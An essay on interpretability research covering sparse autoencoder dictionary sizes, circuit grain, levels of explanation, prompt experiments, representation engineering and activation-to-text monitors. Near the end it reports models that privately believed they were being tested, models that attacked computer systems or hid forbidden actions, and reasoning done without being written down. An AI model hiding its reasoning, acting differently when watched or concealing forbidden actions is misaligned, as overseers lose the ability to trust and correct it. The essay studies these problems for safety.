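In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders find a canonical set of features, one that is unique, complete and atomic (no feature can be divided into simpler ones). They trained eight autoencoders on GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features.

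Researchers tested for completeness by adding features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the smaller dictionary had missed something. When they compared the two smallest dictionaries, 657 of the 1,536 features in the larger one had no close match in the smaller one, including a feature for the phrase "make sure". Most of the others overlapped with features the smaller dictionary already had.

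One test of whether features are atomic was to train a second autoencoder, with a dictionary of only 2,304 entries, on the directions of 49,152 features. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words that start with a capital E, among others. Given such a breakdown, a language model picked the original feature from five options 73% of the time. But the second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so these breakdowns leave out a lot.

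Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete set of atomic features, and they recommend trying several sizes for each task. They don't know whether a canonical set exists.

A larger dictionary is sometimes, but not always, a lower-level description of the same activations. It is lower-level if a punctuation feature splits into features for commas and other marks, since you can infer that a token is punctuation from knowing that it is a comma. But suppose a small dictionary has features for three colours and three shapes, and a larger one has a feature for each of the nine combinations. For a single object, the active features in either dictionary determine those in the other, so the two descriptions are translations of each other and neither is higher-level.

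### Several grains in one dictionary

When a larger dictionary splits a feature into narrower ones, the general feature can stop responding to some of the inputs it should cover, which researchers call absorption. In a small model trained on children's stories, a dictionary of 300 features had one for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, "Lily" had its own feature, and the feature for female words no longer responded to it. Using one feature for "Lily" instead of two reduces the sparsity penalty, but it hides the fact that the model treats Lily as a female name.

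Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, report this example and propose a remedy named after Russian nesting dolls. They train a dictionary of 65,536 features so that its first 2,048 must reconstruct the activations without help from the rest. The first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 must do so too, as must the full set. Apart from a small technical term, the objective adds up the errors:

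objective = sum of ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² for m = 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features, and a separate limit keeps the number of active features low. If "Lily" has its own feature only in the later part of the dictionary, the early features have to reconstruct "Lily" without it, so the feature for female words has to stay active.

On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues compared this dictionary with a standard one, using an average of 40 active features per token:

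| Measure | Standard | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for features that represent a word's first letter | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variation in activations explained | 72% | 70% |

This is a large improvement for a small loss of accuracy. In a test on artificial data with known general and specific features, the Matryoshka dictionary recovered both kinds, while the standard one lost general features whenever a specific one was present. But the researchers built a hierarchy into that data and chose the five sizes. To show that the method finds hierarchies instead of creating them, they would also need to test it on data without one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the method doesn't guarantee the same features in different training runs or when the number of active features changes.

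Features may not always be necessary for finding sparse circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits of neurons can be as sparse as circuits of features. It also found that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether the verb a model produces agrees with its subject.

### Is there a preferred grain?

At a preferred grain, a model's parts would have stable functions, so merging or splitting them would make an explanation worse. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for two signs of this in five models and six tasks, including the one about John and Mary. If a circuit explains how a model does a task, the same parts should appear in most examples of the task. Disabling the circuit should also reduce the model's performance on that task more than disabling another task's circuit does.

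The task's circuit consisted of the parts whose estimated effects were among the largest 10% in at least half of the examples.

| Measure | Heads and neuron blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Proportion of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 89% | 4% |
| Extra accuracy lost by disabling the task's own circuit instead of another's (average) | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

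Heads and blocks recur across examples but are used in every task, while neurons are specific to a task but vary from one example to the next. In Gemma 2 2B, features from a sparse autoencoder were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent. The task about John and Mary was an exception, because disabling its neurons had no effect on accuracy. The model probably relies mostly on attention heads for this task, and the neuron circuits leave them out.

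These results may mean that language models have no preferred grain. Training does not directly select for parts that people can name. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, argue that researchers often supply the concepts in features and circuits and then mistake them for the model's own. The results on dictionary size also fit this reading, since every size gave a different mixture of general, specific and combined features.

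Another reading is that a preferred grain exists but current methods don't find it. Li and Subramani used two methods to estimate which heads and blocks matter. The circuits the two methods found for the same task shared only 23% of their combined parts, while the circuits one of the methods found for different tasks shared 56%. When the choice of method matters more than the choice of task, the results reveal little about the model. Bussmann and colleagues blame absorption on the training objective and greatly reduced it by changing that objective.

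There is strong evidence that present methods are faulty, but it doesn't show that better ones would converge on a single grain. To show that, autoencoders with different objectives, sizes and starting weights would have to learn the same features, and those features would have to predict the effects of new interventions better than broader or narrower ones. For example, if changing a punctuation feature had the same effect on commas, full stops and question marks, even in kinds of text that the researchers hadn't used to find it, separate features for each mark wouldn't improve the predictions.

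Continued disagreement between methods would be evidence against a preferred grain only if the methods had first proved reliable on networks whose parts researchers already knew. Makou and colleagues' network with two rules is a model for such a check. If methods that passed it still found different units in language models, and each set of units predicted the effects of new interventions equally well, the disagreement would be hard to attribute to flaws in the methods.

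The right grain may also vary by task. Li and Subramani disabled only the heads and blocks that were in one task's circuit but not in another's. For five of the six tasks, this harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. For addition, it removed 95% of the accuracy on sums but only 25% on the other tasks. Heads and blocks may therefore be a good grain for explaining addition, even if they are too coarse for the rest.

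## Deployed language models and the questions asked of them

The right kind of explanation for a language model may vary with the person who asks, just as the right grain may vary with the task. When a company's chatbot gives a wrong answer, the customer who received it and the engineer who has to fix it need to know different things. Zednik (2019) used Marr's levels in *Solving the Black Box Problem* to work out what each of them needs.

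### Who asks which question

Zednik turns Marr's levels into four questions: what a system does and why (computational), how it does it (algorithmic), and where, meaning in which physical parts (implementational). His example is a system that estimates the risk of lending money to a bank's customers. A bank teller mainly needs to know what goes in and comes out, such as the format for a date of birth. An applicant who is refused a loan wants to know why, and the answer should mention a low income, not the variable that stores it. The developers need to know how the system combines this information so that they can change it efficiently.

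In this scheme, answering "why" means looking outside the system for the regularity it has picked up. Zednik retells a story, probably apocryphal, about a network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy tanks in photographs, but only because the friendly tanks appeared in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud. A list of its answers would not have revealed the problem.

A real fault in a chatbot shows how the questions differ. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English message in another language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic investigated this before releasing the model. Suppose a company had used such a version on its helpline, and a customer who wrote in English got a reply in Russian.

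| Who asks | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Employee who enters the messages | What does it do? | It replies in Russian to this message, even with "champagne" in place of "vodka". |
| Customer | Why? | It had learned from faulty data to expect a Russian reply to some English messages. |
| Regulator | Why? | A guess about the customer's first language affected the service. |
| Engineer | How? | Its activations represented Russian well before the first Russian word. |
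| Engineer | Where? | On standard computer chips, which had nothing to do with the fault. |

The faulty data paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language. The model had therefore learned a pattern that held only in its training data.

The engineers in this case needed the answer to "why" at least as much as the answer to "how", since the fault was in the data. They found the fault by starting from the model's activations, which Zednik would count as looking inside. His own assignment of questions isn't completely fixed either. He gives examiners, such as regulators, questions about why, but in his conclusion he also gives them questions about how. He also notes that customers may care where a company processes their data, because different countries have different laws.

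Zednik holds that the different explanations are equally legitimate but not equally useful to everyone. Whether an explanation is correct does not depend on who is asking. If the company blamed a broken server, its answer would be false whether the customer or the engineer had asked.

The loan system has a short list of inputs, so a manual can cover most of what the teller needs. A chatbot accepts any text, and nobody can list how it will respond to every message. Even describing what it does therefore requires some theory that predicts its behaviour.

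### Predicting errors from the training task

One such theory starts from the task the model was trained on, which is autoregression, or predicting each word from the words before it. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues predicted that a system trained this way would make more mistakes when the right answer was an improbable piece of text, even on tasks where probability should make no difference.

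The reasoning follows from the rules of probability:

probability of an answer given the prompt ∝ how well the answer fits the prompt × how probable the answer is in general

Suppose a cipher moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "slay" becomes "fynl" and "stay" becomes "fgnl". A model decodes "fynl" with slight uncertainty about the second letter, so "slay" has a fit of 0.8 and "stay" has 0.2. If "stay" is ten times as common, multiplying each word's fit by its relative frequency gives 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for "slay" and 0.2 × 10 = 2 for "stay". The model therefore gives "slay" a probability of 0.8/2.8, or 29%. With the same uncertainty about "fgnl", it would give "stay" a probability of 98%. If the model could decode every letter with certainty, the fits would be 1 and 0, and word frequency wouldn't matter.

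McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable series of words, and 13% of the time when it was improbable. Holtzman and Tan (2025) point out in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* that GPT-4 also had trouble encoding messages in a cipher it could decode. This fits the prediction too, because an encoded message is a very improbable string of letters.

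These models are now old, and the figures are useful mainly as a test of the reasoning. In 2024, McCoy and other researchers repeated the cipher task with GPT-4 writing out its steps, and its accuracy still ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how probable the answer was. The same year, McCoy's group tested o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. It did much better, especially on unusual versions of common tasks, but it was still more accurate and needed less reasoning when the answer was probable.

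The theory predicted the direction of the effect before anyone looked inside the models, which is impressive for an account that uses so little information. It didn't predict the effect's size or how quickly it would shrink. Training for o1 also rewarded good reasoning, so next-word prediction was only part of its task. An account of newer models has to include this later training.

Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, reject the much stronger conclusion some people draw, that a system trained to predict words can only repeat patterns from its training text. They argue that it rests on a misunderstanding of optimisation, because a simple objective can reward complicated ways of meeting it. They also stress that nobody has been able to predict many of the models' abilities from the objective, the data and the network's design. McCoy's results don't support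 that conclusion either. They show that probability affects how often a model makes mistakes, which could also happen in a system that decodes letters one by one.

### Prompts as experiments

McCoy's group changed the prompt and measured the answers, which required no access to the models' weights. Holtzman and Tan argue that such work is a science of behaviour and deserves the same respect as the study of neurons and circuits. They distinguish it from prompt engineering, which looks for wording that works without trying to explain why. A prompt experiment tests a falsifiable claim, for example that adding "let's think step by step" makes a model better at mathematics. Researchers can run the same model again with one detail changed, which they can't do with a person who remembers the first attempt.

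Holtzman and Tan cite Jonas and Kording's study of the 6502 processor as a warning against ignoring how a system is meant to be controlled. Jonas and Kording ran no custom programs on the processor, but anyone can run the equivalent of a custom program on a language model by writing a prompt.

Keller and Eisenmann describe a series of experiments that shows how much researchers can learn from prompts. In a standard psychological test, someone finds an unopened bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the test-taker has to say what that person thinks is inside. GPT-3.5 correctly answered "chocolate". When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, the model often still answered "chocolate". The obvious explanation is that it was repeating the usual ending of a familiar story. But other researchers found that models got many of Ullman's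 altered stories right if the prompt spelled out what the changes implied, for example that someone can see what is in a transparent bag. This suggests that the models could keep track of beliefs but had missed a fact about the physical world. It doesn't completely rule out the first explanation, because the extra sentence also makes the right answer more probable.

Prompts can't always distinguish between two explanations of a model's behavior. For example, the two procedures for predicting coin flips always give the same predictions, so no prompt could show which one a model uses. By List's definition, a complete description of a model's answers is at a higher level than a description of its weights, because the weights determine the answers but many sets of weights could produce the same answers. Prompting is therefore a good way to find out what a model does, but is less reliable for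 finding out how the model does it.

There is now reason to doubt Holtzman and Tan's further claim that language models don't change their behaviour because someone is observing them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs in Claude's activations that it sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. These signs were more common in tests than in real conversations, and became less common when researchers made the tests more realistic. If a model acts differently when it suspects a test, a prompt experiment may show only how the model behaves in experiments.

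### Starting from parts or from patterns

Researchers who look inside language models disagree about where to begin. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared their work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. They began with attention-only transformers of at most two layers, hoping to find simple patterns that would also help explain larger models.

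In May 2025 Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued against mechanistic interpretability in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They said that behaviour in a complex system depends on so many interactions that no account of the parts is likely to be both accurate and short enough for a person to understand. They also thought years of work on mechanisms had produced little of practical use. They recommended starting from patterns across a whole network.

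Hendrycks had helped to develop one way of doing this, called representation engineering, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. To find a pattern for honesty, for example, researchers can follow these steps:

1. Give the model pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they ask for an honest or a dishonest answer.
2. Record the activations in one layer for both prompts in each pair.
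3. Find the direction along which the pairs differ most.
4. Measure how far new activations lie in that direction, or add the direction to them and see how the model's behaviour changes.

If a layer had two neurons, with activations of (3, 5) for honest answers and (3, 1) for dishonest ones, the direction from dishonest to honest would be (0, 1). Finding it doesn't require knowing what either neuron does on its own.

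The method also has weaknesses. The researchers choose the concept and write the prompts, so they will find a direction for honesty whether or not the model represents honesty as a single concept. A direction may also control a model's answers even though the model does not normally use it, as with the parasite features.

The complexity of language models also doesn't establish that whole-network patterns are useful for explaining them. The gas in two chambers is complex too, but a count of the molecules on one side predicts the next count as well as the full detail does. Whole-network patterns would be as useful as that count only if they predicted one another nearly as well as the network's full detail does. That may be true of some patterns in language models.

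Research on mechanisms also provides evidence that a model's parts are hard to interpret. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that even perfect features would share limited space as information passes between layers. Two features can therefore have a strong connection in the weights even if they are never active together. A researcher who reads the weights like a program could mistake this connection for a step in the calculation.

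Parts can also look alike and do different things. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both respond to the word "green". When a model had to name the colour of grass, suppressing the first changed its answer to "red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The second fed into features for the numerical colour codes used by programmers, and suppressing it changed the model's code for green, 00FF00, to the code for blue. Researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick out the feature that mattered from each of ten groups of similar ones. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.5, it scored 0.446 when given the usual descriptions of each feature and 0.355 when also given each feature's connections. The improvement is modest, but it supports McClamrock's point that a part's role depends on its context.

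Other researchers think a network's parts are easier to understand than most people assumed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata re-examined InceptionV1, an image network that had helped convince researchers that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data. He believes researchers can now understand most neurons even in very large models, though he calls this a working hypothesis. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites a report from his company, Goodfire, that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a language model increased its prediction error by only 2.9%. This average could hide large effects on rare inputs, which may be the ones that matter most for safety.

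If Cammarata is right, one major obstacle to working up from the parts is gone. But that wouldn't answer Hendrycks and Hiscott's main objection, which concerns the number of interactions. Every transistor in the 6502 does something simple, but knowing this wasn't enough to explain the processor.

Much of this dispute is about where to start, and a researcher can start at either end and check the results at the other. In 2024, Martina Vilas and colleagues proposed something like this in a framework based on cognitive neuroscience, which had already been through similar arguments. Vilas and colleagues wanted explanations that connect a model's behaviour, its algorithm and the parts that carry it out. Ku and colleagues' programme for studying models at all of Marr's levels has a similar aim. Research on the barn owl is a good precedent, since the algorithm came first and guided the search for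 the circuit.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Two of the best-known teams that study mechanisms have since changed direction. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to solving particular safety problems. Anthropic's team described a similar change on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its main aim had been to understand networks fully by dividing them into meaningful components and describing how these interact. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing how models think at different levels of abstraction.

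This is partly because a complete account has proved difficult, and partly because people have begun to ask different questions. Anthropic investigates cases in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, to find out what the model was "thinking" at the time. Reading a model's written reasoning may become less helpful, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

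Zednik's list doesn't exactly cover someone who monitors a model as it works. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says such a person needs to tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended, so that they can detect mistakes or unauthorised actions. A full account of the mechanism may be of little use to them if it arrives a month later.

Lindsey reports that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses such tools as the basis for monitors of its deployed models, although they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The tool that helped to explain the Russian replies works in this way. One copy of the language model learns to turn a set of activations into a short text, and another copy learns to turn the text back into activations. Training rewards the pair for making the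 result close to the original:

share of variation recovered = 1 − (average squared error / average squared distance from the mean)

Always guessing the average activations would score 0, and reproducing the actual activations exactly would score 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the two copies on summaries of text, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

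They also tested whether the translations describe something the model uses. Claude was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the translation at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit in the translation with a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model. About half the time, the second line then ended with the new rhyme, usually "mouse" or "house". This is reasonable evidence that Claude had planned its rhyme, but the translations contain mistakes. For a passage about a royal dynasty, for instance, a translation might name a king the passage never mentions. Claims that appear in the translations at several neighbouring words are more likely to be true.

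A high score shows that the text contains enough information to rebuild most of the activations, but some sentences may still be wrong because training never checks them against the facts. The text also describes the model's state at one point, not the steps that led to it. That may be enough for someone who needs to know whether a model represents its input as a likely test, but an engineer who wants to know how the model adds 36 and 59 would still need something like a circuit.

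The success of these tools shows that answering some questions about a model's internal states is easier than fully explaining its mechanisms. A full explanation may still exist, since the difficulty may lie in present methods, as Cammarata thinks. It is also unclear whether the translations count as higher-level descriptions. They omit detail, but List's definition requires a higher-level description to put each state in exactly one group, and the translator generates text partly at random, so the same activations can produce different texts. To learn more about how texts and features are related, researchers could change a claim in the text, separately change the matching feature, and check whether the model responds in the same way to both changes.
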